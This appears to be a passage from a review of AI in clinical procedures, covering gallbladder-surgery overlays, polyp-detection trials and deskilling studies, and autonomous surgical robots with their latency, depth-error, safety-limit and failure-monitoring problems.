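A coloured zone is meant to draw the surgeon's eye, but it may also lead the surgeon to look less at everything else. Cosma and colleagues list this "attentional tunnelling" among the main risks of live guidance, along with clutter, ignored alerts and automation bias. A surgeon concentrating on the edge of a Go zone might be slow to notice bleeding at the side of the picture, even if the zone is correct.

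The concern that gallbladder overlays may cause surgeons to miss unexpected events still rests more on argument than on evidence. The two offline experiments scored answers about anatomy, so a participant could have done very well while missing something unexpected. A direct test would show surgeons the same video with and without the overlay, include an event that the overlay does not mark, such as a slipping clip, and record how many surgeons notice it and how quickly.

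Display design may reduce the risk. Cosma and colleagues suggest that a short prompt at a decision point could be easier to interpret than continuous colour. They also suggest letting surgeons hide the overlay, distinguishing visible structures from those the software has inferred, and avoiding any green light that seems to give permission to cut. These proposals are sensible, though a short prompt could still come at a bad moment. Cosma and colleagues want live studies to measure visual attention and to include deliberate software failures to see whether surgeons recover from them.

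### Withholding a verdict and finding the duct another way

Software can be set to withhold an answer when the anatomy is difficult, and Xiang and colleagues measured the trade-off. They set a stricter threshold to limit false confirmations among disputed videos as well as overall. On the test set, it wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos instead of 8, and 7 of the 238 inadequate videos instead of 25. But it confirmed only 6 of the 62 adequate videos at the right time, compared with 22 before. Of its 15 confirmations, 7 were wrong, because inadequate videos were much more common than adequate ones. At this level of accuracy, a confirmation is weak evidence that a video is adequate, so the useful output is "not confirmed".

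When the software withholds guidance, it should also help the surgeon decide what to do next. Cosma and colleagues propose that it prompt the surgeon to reconsider the exposure, the pull on the gallbladder, the critical view or the need for a bailout. If the software gives no output, the surgeon should proceed as though it were not there.

Instead of hiding the output, a display could show that experts would probably disagree about whether the triangle is clear, so the surgeon knows where to look again. The challenge results suggest that models can learn to predict such disagreement. The best entry's probabilities typically differed from the confidence-weighted labels by about 0.15, compared with about 0.35 for the retrained older model. The team with the highest mean average precision came ninth on this measure, so developers have to train and test for this separately.

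Unlike either of these safeguards, fluorescence imaging adds information about ducts that the camera can't otherwise see. Staff inject indocyanine green, a dye that the liver passes into the bile, and the ducts glow under near-infrared light, sometimes through a thin covering of tissue. The signal is weaker when the tissue is thick or inflamed, or when the dose is poorly timed.

Adding AI to the fluorescence image can bring back the original problem. One detector recognised the common bile duct in 465 of 468 short clips that showed it, but also reported it in 25 of 31 clips that did not. Its accuracy was 94.4%, while a program that reported the duct in every clip would have reached 93.8%. Cosma and colleagues found no evidence that AI improves on a surgeon reading the fluorescence unaided.

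The surgeon can also take an X-ray called a cholangiogram during the operation. They make a small opening in what they believe is the cystic duct, inject contrast dye through a fine tube, and see on the X-ray where the duct leads. If they have opened the common bile duct by mistake, the X-ray can reveal it while the damage is still a small cut that they can repair.

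## Polyp detection during colonoscopy

Polyp detectors have been tested in more than 40 randomised trials with tens of thousands of patients, whereas live tests of anatomy guidance have been small. The polyp trials show fairly clearly that the software helps doctors find more polyps, but whether it prevents cancer is still unknown.

Most bowel cancers develop from polyps, according to NICE's guidance for England's National Health Service (NHS), *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026). The most important kinds are adenomas and sessile serrated lesions. Both can turn into cancer, but sessile serrated lesions are harder to spot. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel. They inspect the bowel wall while withdrawing the tube, which takes about ten minutes, and remove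 suspicious polyps.

### Boxes on live video

The detector is a neural network trained on images in which experts have marked polyps. For each video frame, it returns the position of anything that resembles a polyp, with a confidence score. The software draws a box around each candidate that scores above a threshold, and some systems also play a sound. The endoscopist decides whether the boxed tissue is a polyp and whether to remove it. In *The AI in the room*, published by the Association of Surgeons of Great Britain and Ireland (ASGBI), a surgeon recalls feeling briefly irritated when a detector boxed a flat lesion that the surgeon had just passed over.

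The software can't find a polyp that the camera never records. The bowel wall is folded, and a polyp behind a fold won't appear in the video unless the endoscopist flattens the fold or looks behind it. In a letter to *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) point out that current devices don't warn the endoscopist about exposing too little of the wall or withdrawing the colonoscope too quickly.

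This limits what a better detector can achieve. Suppose polyps are spread evenly, the camera records 85% of the wall, and the software boxes 95% of the polyps in view. The software then boxes about 81% of all polyps, and a perfect detector would box only 85%.

Leftover stool can also hide the bowel wall. Endoscopists score cleanliness from 0 to 3 in each of three segments. Norway's national quality registry requires a total of at least 6 and no segment below 2 (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Without the minimum for each segment, scores of 3, 3 and 0 would pass, even though stool hid most of one segment.

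Detectors can fail to mark flat lesions that are in full view, because the lesions' edges blend into the surrounding tissue. Shahnaz Sultan, who co-wrote a US guideline on these systems, said in a press release quoted by Patient Care Online (2025) that "AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions". Detectors may also miss lesions in unfamiliar tissue. NICE considers it uncertain whether they work as well in people with inflammatory bowel disease, whose bowels may look different and whom many trials excluded.

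The software can also miss a polyp because it waits to confirm a detection before drawing a box. Folds, bubbles and bits of stool can trigger false boxes, many of them brief, so a developer might require the software to detect the same candidate in ten consecutive frames first. At 25 frames a second, that takes 0.4 seconds, so a polyp visible for only 0.3 seconds gets no box. If the detector recognises a polyp in 90% of frames and its errors are independent, it has only a 35% chance of recognising the polyp in all ten frames of a given sequence. Dropping the rule would make boxes appear sooner, but they would flicker and more of them would be false.

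### More adenomas, mostly small ones

Accuracy on recorded images is therefore weak evidence of what happens during a procedure. Most trials instead measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, so finding a second adenoma in the same patient doesn't change the rate.

Early results were impressive. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* cites an Italian trial in which the rate rose from 40% to 54%, mainly because endoscopists found more polyps smaller than 9 mm. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) later based its position on a review of 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients. These are the main pooled results in its statement, by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*:

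| Outcome | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Share of adenomas missed | 35% | 16% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Detection rate for non-neoplastic (harmless) polyps | 28.8% | 34.0% |

The figures for the share of adenomas missed come from a much smaller group, 2,018 people in six studies. Researchers examine each patient twice in a row and count an adenoma as missed if they find it only the second time. An adenoma hidden behind a fold both times isn't counted, so the true shares are probably higher.

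Advanced adenomas, which are large or look more abnormal under the microscope, are the most likely to become cancer. They made up only about one in 20 of the extra adenomas, and the uncertainty range includes no increase. The evidence on serrated lesions conflicts. A meta-analysis of 28 trials, described in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, found no significant difference in their detection. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pooled 48 trials, found that detection rose 36% with the ENDO-AID system and 25% with GI Genius.

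Endoscopists also remove more harmless tissue. In the 28-trial analysis, removals of hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless, rose by 39%. Some detectors also predict whether a polyp is harmless. This feature might eventually reduce these removals, but NICE wants it used only in research for now.

### Smaller gains in later studies

Several newer trials found little or no improvement. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised 1,356 people at centres in Taiwan that already found many adenomas. Detection was no worse with the software than without it, and rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup who had tested positive for blood in the stool. The extra detections in that subgroup were mostly tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up. In a trial of 1,373 people reported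 in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, the adenoma detection rate was 54.7% with the software and 53.9% without, although the software raised detection of serrated lesions from 6.0% to 9.0%.

Very good endoscopists leave fewer adenomas for software to find, which might explain these results. This ceiling effect doesn't explain the trial in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, where the detection rate was only 32.9% without the software and 34.5% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the Danish trial described in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, the detection rate rose from 46.6% to 59.1% with the software, even though it was already high without it.

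Endoscopists' experience doesn't explain the pattern either. The Danish gain was significant only among experts, but in Norway, Pedersen and colleagues found a gain only among endoscopists who had done 1,000 colonoscopies or fewer. These endoscopists' detection rate for polyps at least 5 mm across rose from 31.9% to 39.5%.

Results from routine use are just as mixed. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, reports that the benefits were sometimes smaller than in conventional trials, though one large trial in everyday practice found a gain. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* reports that the detection rate at a rural US hospital rose from 30.1% to 35.8% after three doctors began using a detector. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed.

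Part of the gap may come from trial design, because endoscopists can see whether the software is on and know that somebody is counting what they find. Bretthauer and colleagues also rate the certainty of the pooled evidence on adenoma detection as low, partly because trials with disappointing results may not have been published.

### From adenomas to cancers

No randomised trial has shown that polyp detectors reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it, so the guideline panels relied on a simulation of 100,000 people in their sixties. Over ten years, it predicted 82 cancers and 15 deaths per 10,000 people examined without the software, and 71 cancers and 13 deaths with it. The uncertainty ranges include a possible increase in both cancers and deaths. With the software, 635 more people per 10,000 would need follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented.

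Even the predicted 11 fewer cancers may be an overestimate. The simulation takes the link between detection rates and cancer from a study of endoscopists, which found that patients get less cancer when their endoscopist finds more adenomas. But endoscopists with high detection rates probably clean and inspect the bowel more thoroughly, so they find dangerous lesions as well as tiny ones. Software that raises the rate mainly by marking tiny adenomas may not protect patients as much.

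In 2025, panels drawing on largely the same evidence reached different positions on computer-aided detection (CADe). The American Gastroenterological Association's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* makes no recommendation for or against it. The BMJ panel's *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) makes a weak recommendation against routine use. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour, limited to screening and to follow-up of earlier polyps.

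The BMJ and ESGE panels differed mostly over what patients would want. ESGE's majority thought most well-informed patients would accept extra follow-up for a small chance of avoiding cancer, while the BMJ panel gave more weight to the burden of that follow-up. Neither panel had studies that asked patients about these detectors, so surveys could settle part of the disagreement well before any trial has enough cancer cases to show whether the detectors prevent cancer.

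In March 2026, NICE instead allowed the NHS to use six systems for four years, provided that the companies collect evidence on the size and type of adenomas found and on cancers diagnosed after a colonoscopy. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE, 2026) invited comments on its draft guidance until 5 July 2026.

### Trusting the boxes too much, or too little

Automation bias can lead an endoscopist to remove normal tissue because the software marked it, or to dismiss a suspicious patch because the software didn't mark it.

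Some experimental evidence supports both. Levartovsky and Kopylov describe an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists using a detector moved their eyes a shorter distance and mistook normal bowel wall for polyps more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that endoscopists using AI wait for boxes instead of searching systematically. That is plausible, but the boxes could also have shortened the eye path by making the search more efficient, and a shorter path doesn't show that anyone missed a polyp.

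Alarm fatigue has the opposite effect. After many false alerts, a person responds more slowly or not at all, and may dismiss a real alert. Polyp detectors are prone to this because most frames show healthy bowel, so false boxes can far outnumber correct ones, as with the monitor for instrument outlines. Pedersen and colleagues report that some endoscopists found the sound signal especially disturbing and that false boxes could be exhausting. These complaints don't show how often a tired endoscopist ignores a correct box.

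### Detection without the software in Poland

Regular use of a detector may also make endoscopists worse at finding polyps without one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced ENDO-AID in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so the same endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it.

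The study looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, comparing those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while staff got used to the system. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a review that appeared before the final paper, gives the later rate as 22.1%.

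Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists had come to rely on the software and were less focused without it. However, the study wasn't randomised, and other conditions changed during it. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), argues that tiredness or shorter appointments could have lowered detection. The study has no data on withdrawal time to test this.

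The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, which would lower detection, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Adjusting for sex and for age over or under 60 barely changed the result. But the adjustment ignores age differences within each age group, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

The results of colonoscopies done with the software are harder to explain by a loss of skill alone. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have produced similar figures by lowering detection in every colonoscopy, with the software offsetting part of the drop. Over-reliance could also have produced them if endoscopists searched less carefully whether or not the software was on.

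Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that if regular use of a detector weakens unaided performance, the control groups in earlier trials may have done worse than normal, which would exaggerate the software's benefit. This could apply to trials in which the same endoscopists alternated between working with and without the detector, but the argument depends on the Polish drop being a real loss of skill.

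Whatever the cause, the drop didn't extend to the most dangerous polyps. Endoscopists found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after.

### Replies and later studies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter to the journal, distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. An endoscopist who can rely on a detector may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole colon wall, which could help patients. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let unaided skills lapse, because the software will sometimes be unavailable or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors reply that their study is hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

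Pedersen and colleagues have since published the most direct test of whether detection falls after endoscopists stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, while, and after using GI Genius. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the detection rate for polyps at least 5 mm across was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. The odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study (odds ratio 0.69). The less experienced group's rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but there was almost no change after adjustment for differences between patients.

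The two studies may be compatible. The Polish endoscopists alternated between working with and without the software, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any over-reliance might have faded. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which may account for much of the Polish decline. The less experienced Norwegians had up to two years to improve through practice, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

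In a Japanese study, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and found no decline in their unaided detection. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls this a "reassuring signal". Over three years, though, ordinary learning could again mask a loss of skill. Overall, the evidence for lasting deskilling is weak, but endoscopists may search less carefully on days without the software.

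### Measuring what the camera saw

A detector can't report a polyp outside its view, so hospitals need a separate measure of how thoroughly the endoscopist inspected the bowel. They already record whether the colonoscope reached the far end, how clean each segment was and how long the withdrawal took. Withdrawal time is a crude measure, since an endoscopist can spend ten minutes looking mostly at one side of the bowel. It should exclude time spent removing polyps, because otherwise a detector that prompts more removals will make the inspection look more thorough than it was.

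Software could measure coverage more directly by building a 3D model of the bowel from successive frames and marking gaps in its surface. A warning about a gap behind a fold would be useful while the tube is still nearby. But the bowel stretches and contracts, and liquid can cover the wall, so the software would have to count only surface that was clearly visible in the frames. Developers could test the software in an artificial bowel with a known surface before relying on its coverage percentages.

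Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals separately audit each team's detection with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with the software off. Choosing the days without AI at random, as the Polish centres' trial did, would stop endoscopists from saving the software for difficult patients. Some patients would miss a possible benefit, but the uncertainty in the guidelines makes this easier to justify.

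The audit would take a long time because it would need many colonoscopies. After 100 colonoscopies, a detection rate of 28% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A hospital would need about 825 colonoscopies from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one endoscopist's detection rate. Pooling results from several endoscopists shortens the audit but can hide one person's decline. The audit should also count advanced adenomas and serrated lesions separately, because a rise in tiny adenomas could hide a fall in either.

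Limits on false alerts should apply to whole procedures rather than single frames. Developers should report how many false boxes appear per colonoscopy, how long they last, and how many polyps the system misses at the same setting. Without the count of missed polyps, a manufacturer could meet the limit by raising the confidence threshold, which would probably remove boxes from flat lesions first. Letting endoscopists turn off the alert sound but keep the boxes would address one common complaint without losing any detections.

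## Surgical robots that act on what they see

When a polyp detector marks a fold of healthy bowel, the endoscopist glances at it and moves on. A robot that acts on camera images moves without anyone first checking what its software has identified. If the software locates a duct 3 mm to the left of its true position, the instrument goes 3 mm too far left, and the surgeon can only react once the movement has begun.

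The robot's movement also changes the next image. A grasper that closes slightly off target pulls the tissue into a shape that may be missing from the training data, so the next movement is likely to be worse. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) cites this compounding of errors as one reason learned policies, the programs that turn images into movements, fail in unfamiliar conditions.

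Recorded video can't reveal the problem, because the recording stays the same whatever the software does. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, found that tests on recordings can favor the worse version of a policy. They measured how closely each version predicted a surgeon's recorded movements and ran each one 16 times in a simulator. As they retrained more of the vision network, the prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from its entry port rose from 6% to 69%.

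### Levels of autonomy

Researchers grade surgical robots from Level 0 (no autonomy) to Level 5 (full autonomy), on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving vehicles. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded the 49 robots it identified in FDA records from 2015 to 2023, using a version of the scale that starts at Level 1.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots | Example |
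|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2 | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3 | Also generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for joint replacements |
| 4 | Makes most decisions under supervision | 0 | |
| 5 | Operates with no surgeon involved | 0 | |

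That count is almost three years old, but Shahid, Fatima and colleagues still relied on it in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (August 2026). They identified no Level 4 or 5 device in clinical use, and found no report of a robot trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, acting autonomously inside a person.

Most "robotic surgery" is remote control, in which the surgeon moves a set of handles and the instruments copy the movement. A remote-controlled robot can still have an autonomous function. The Senhance robot, for example, can move its own camera, so Lee and colleagues put it at Level 2.

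Few of the autonomous functions on the market depend on live images of soft tissue. TSolution One follows a plan based on the patient's bone, which keeps its shape. The ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants, is closer to the systems in this section. Its maker says in its marketing that the robot tracks each follicle and adjusts for patient movement, though a mistake would mean losing only a follicle.

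Papers assign different autonomy levels to the same kinds of robots. Pescio and colleagues put most commercial robots at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at Level 1. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 paper on operating rooms, rates robotic bone milling at Level 4 instead of Level 3. An international technical report, described in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, takes the more useful approach of assessing how far the machine generates options, selects one, executes it and monitors the result. A bone-milling robot executes the cut, but the surgeon approves the plan and watches the cutter, whatever level the robot is assigned.

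### From an alert to a moving camera

Medtronic's Instrument Exit Point is vision software that only informs the surgeon. It works with Hugo, a remote-controlled robot that the FDA cleared for urologic surgery in December 2025, according to Medtronic (2025). The software tracks three Hugo instruments that seal or cut tissue with electric current. When one leaves the camera's view, a mark on a separate monitor shows where it was last visible.

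The FDA cleared the software on 4 June 2026, and the published summary describes its function as informational only. It doesn't control equipment or estimate where the instrument went. The mark disappears after a limited time so that surgeons won't rely on it too much, and a label identifies it as an exit point rather than a current position. Medtronic described the application more broadly, as AI that supports decision-making during procedures, according to MedTech Dive.

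The software analyses about ten frames a second, so an instrument moving at 50 mm a second travels about 5 mm between frames. This matters little for a mark that shows the surgeon roughly where to look. Medtronic tested the timing and position of the marks on surgical video and had users try the software in mock operating rooms. The results met preset criteria, according to the summary, which doesn't give the figures.

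A robotic camera holder uses what it sees to move the camera but not the instruments. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), a robot arm held the laparoscope during surgery on a live pig, alternating between following the surgeon's instruments and responding to a handle. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports that automatic camera control throughout complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects gave the surgeon a better view and a lower workload than a human assistant did.

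Even here, the feedback loop can make an error harder to correct. If the camera follows the wrong instrument, the right one leaves the picture, and the software no longer has the information it needs to find that instrument again.

### Clipping and cutting on pig organs

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Johns Hopkins University, describes a robot whose instruments a learned policy controls directly. The robot, a research version of the da Vinci, performed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on organs taken from pigs. It used images from the endoscope and from small cameras mounted near the instruments' wrists.

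This stage is a long sequence of small tasks. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of the same stage, divides it into 17. If a robot completed each task 99% of the time and could not recover from mistakes, it would finish all 17 only 84% of the time. At 95% per task, it would finish all 17 only 42% of the time.

SRT-H has two policies. According to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), the high-level policy produces an instruction for the current task, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that selects between them. The low-level policy receives the selected instruction and generates the arm movements.

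The team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some, the operator deliberately created a problem, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. These examples carried the correction flag, so the high-level policy learned which situations call for a correction. In one recorded run, the clip applier moved toward both tubes when it should have clipped one, and the high-level policy redirected it. In other runs, the policy corrected an overshoot and a failed grasp.

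The high-level policy's ability to correct errors is a strength, but it isn't an independent check because the policy also works from camera images. The policy may not correct a clip on the wrong duct if the image looks like a successful step.

The wrist cameras may also matter a lot. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on simulating surgical robots, reports that a version of SRT-H without them placed two of the clips and cut the duct in 7 of 9 attempts. However, nine attempts are too few to measure how much difference the cameras make.

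### What eight successes can prove

The full system completed the stage without human intervention on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had trained on. A robot that succeeded only half the time would have about a 0.4% chance of succeeding on all eight, so the result is good evidence that the method works on new specimens from the same setting.

Eight successes in a row are very weak evidence about rare failures. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Cosma's review estimates that surgeons cause a major bile duct injury in at most about 0.36% of keyhole gallbladder removals. To show with 95% confidence that a robot's rate was no higher, researchers would need about 830 consecutive operations without such an injury.

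Those operations would also have to be on living patients, because an organ on a bench leaves out much of what makes surgery hard. A torn artery doesn't bleed, breathing doesn't move the organ, and the robot cut with scissors, so there was no smoke. The team put red dye on the tissue to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well although it had never trained on tissue that looked like that. But dye doesn't well up and hide the duct after a bad cut. The test also began after the dissection that exposes the duct and artery, which is the hardest part for a human surgeon.

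Simulation could supply more trials, but it tends to overestimate how well the robot performs. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* describes a model that generates video of what would follow each movement. In suturing exercises, success rates in the generated video were on average 14 percentage points higher than the real robot's. When the model had trained only on successful examples, the gap was 32.5 points. Sometimes the generated needle snapped into a gripper that wasn't lined up with it.

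### Three of four live rabbits

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues tested a learned policy on living animals. They put sensors on a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four rabbits, and trained the policy on the recordings. Two robot arms controlled by the policy then operated on four other rabbits with an instrument that cuts using electric current.

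The robot completed the removal in three of the four rabbits. Each time, it worked for 15 to 34 seconds, from the first approach to the final cut, without the surgeon touching the instruments. All four rabbits were alive a week later. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

The surgeon still had to press a key to tell the policy which phase of the operation it was in. Yee and colleagues had built a vision program to identify the phase automatically, but on cadavers it typically jumped to the final phase within about 11 seconds. With the endoscope used on the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of the control steps, which is a clear case of domain shift.

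An otherwise good policy can fail when it is given the wrong phase. In the simulator, the policy completed its approach in 13 of 16 runs when it received the correct phase, but in only 4 of 16 when it got the phase from the vision program. SRT-H's high-level policy did a similar task well, but it was tested on the same kind of robot and organ it was trained on.

### Ten millimetres in 200 milliseconds

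The rabbit robot could move at up to 50 mm a second and took a new control step every 200 milliseconds. At top speed, its tip could travel 10 mm between steps, as in the earlier example of an outline that lags behind the instrument.

Suppose a robot is supposed to stop when the picture shows the tip touching the duct. If the image and the command together take 200 milliseconds, a tip moving at 50 mm a second will be 10 mm too deep when it stops. To keep the overshoot to 1 mm, the robot would have to approach at no more than 5 mm a second.

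Faster computing solves only part of this problem. The rabbit policy usually needed about 24 milliseconds to calculate a step. The endoscope in the demonstrations added 55 milliseconds, and the arm took another 85 to begin responding. This total delay of 164 milliseconds corresponds to 8 mm of movement at full speed. The arm then caught up gradually, with a time constant of 205 milliseconds, so during steady movement it trailed its commands by about another 10 mm.

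To compensate for the delay, the policy plans 16 steps at a time, and the software skips the first one or two because they are out of date before the arm can perform them. This works when engineers have measured the delay, but it doesn't help if the patient coughs during it.

The simulated robot performed worse when it updated its plan more often. When it made a new plan after every step instead of every three steps, the share of runs with an instrument too far from its port rose from 19% to 69%. Successive plans may have pulled the arm in slightly different directions, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

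### How a depth error becomes force

A stereo endoscope measures depth from disparity, the sideways shift of a point between the left and right pictures:

depth = focal length × distance between lenses / disparity

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 4 mm apart, a point 80 mm away has a disparity of 50 pixels. If the software measures 49, it calculates a depth of 81.6 mm, which is 1.6 mm too far. At 40 mm, the same one-pixel mistake causes an error of 0.4 mm. Blur, glare and smoke make such mistakes more likely.

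A robot that aims for the calculated surface therefore pushes 1.6 mm into the tissue. If the tissue has a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre, the force is 0.8 newtons, about the weight of an 80-gram object. If the tissue is a thin layer over bone with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, the force is 16 newtons. The picture may look nearly the same in both cases. An arm that controls only its position makes this worse, because its motors push harder until the tip reaches the target.

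If the system underestimates depth, the instrument stops short and closes without grasping the tissue. Yee and colleagues found that small depth errors in the training data were enough to make a task fail. When they left timing differences between the sensors uncorrected, the depth error was 2.7 mm instead of 1.4 mm, and a policy trained on that data lifted the tissue in 3 of 16 simulated runs instead of 13.

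They also had good reason not to rely on the camera for these measurements, because software that located the instrument's shaft in the endoscope image had a median error of 10.7 mm on their equipment.

### Limits on where, how fast and how hard

A forbidden region is a volume that the control software blocks the instrument from entering, whatever the policy commands. It needs a margin that covers the position error plus the distance the instrument travels before it can stop. With a position error of 2 mm and a delay of 200 milliseconds, the margin is 12 mm if the instrument moves at 50 mm a second, but only 4 mm at 10 mm a second. A 12 mm margin around the common bile duct would probably make gallbladder surgery impossible, so the region is useful only with a speed limit.

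The region also has to follow the tissue, even when a tool hides the tissue from the camera. If the same image is used to steer the instrument and position the region, one error can shift both, and the instrument will avoid the wrong area. Sensors that don't rely on the image avoid this problem. A force sensor at the tip can detect contact that the depth estimate missed, and sensors in the arm's joints measure the arm's position without a camera.

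The rabbit robot had a simple limit of this kind. It would stop if a shaft moved more than 5 mm from the port in the abdominal wall, because pushing sideways there can tear the opening. While the policy controlled the arms, no shaft moved more than 0.84 mm from its port. Every breach of the limit that day happened while a person was controlling the arms remotely.

A force limit can prevent crushing and tearing, but the right limit depends on the tissue, and a blade or hot tip damages it with very little force. Yee and colleagues therefore allowed electric current to flow only when five conditions were met. The policy's signal had to exceed a threshold, it had to do so in two consecutive requests, the jaws had to be closed, and the operator had to have armed the system and enabled an interlock. The jaws were closed throughout the 10.8 seconds of cutting, but all five conditions could be met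 with the wrong tissue between the jaws.

Shahid and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation designed around regulators' requirements.

### Noticing that the robot is failing

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained only on successful runs. The monitor learns how the images normally change after a given series of commands, and raises an alarm when the actual images differ too much from that pattern. For example, if the robot lifts its gripper but the needle stays on the table, the images no longer match the commands.

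They tested it on four tasks, two simulated and two on a real research robot, with 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones:

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| New monitor, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| New monitor, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Vision-language model, wrist camera | 17.8% | 16.2% |

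Some earlier surgical robots requested help when their policies disagreed with each other. This signal missed about two-thirds of the failures, perhaps because the policies shared training data and so made the same mistakes, as other such models do.

The gap between the two cameras is a practical problem because surgeons normally work with an endoscope alone, whose view may be closer to the fixed camera's. The tests also used one operator's demonstrations and artificial tissue, so bleeding or breathing could change the results in either direction.

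If a 2.5% false-alarm rate applied independently to each of 17 tasks in a procedure, about one procedure in three would have at least one false alarm.

The wrist-camera alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. Simulated blood on the lens took 0.07 seconds to detect, but a needle in an unfamiliar starting position took 3.4 seconds. An instrument moving at 10 mm a second travels about 10 mm during the average delay, so a monitor like this can't replace speed and force limits that act immediately.

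### Stopping and handing back control

An industrial robot can usually stop safely when something goes wrong. Stopping a surgical robot can be dangerous because it may be holding a needle halfway through a vessel while the patient's breathing moves the tissue. If the tissue moves 10 mm against the motionless instrument and pushes back with 0.5 newtons per millimetre, the force reaches 5 newtons without any command from the policy.

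Letting the arm go limp avoids that force but could drop the liver onto the area where the surgeon is working. Opening the jaws is right if they have gripped the bowel by mistake, but dangerous if they are pinching a bleeding artery closed. The electric current should nearly always switch off. For the arm and jaws, engineers have to define a safe stop for each step of the operation, and the robot can choose the right one only if it has identified the step correctly. The phase program that failed on the rabbits shows that software can get the step wrong.

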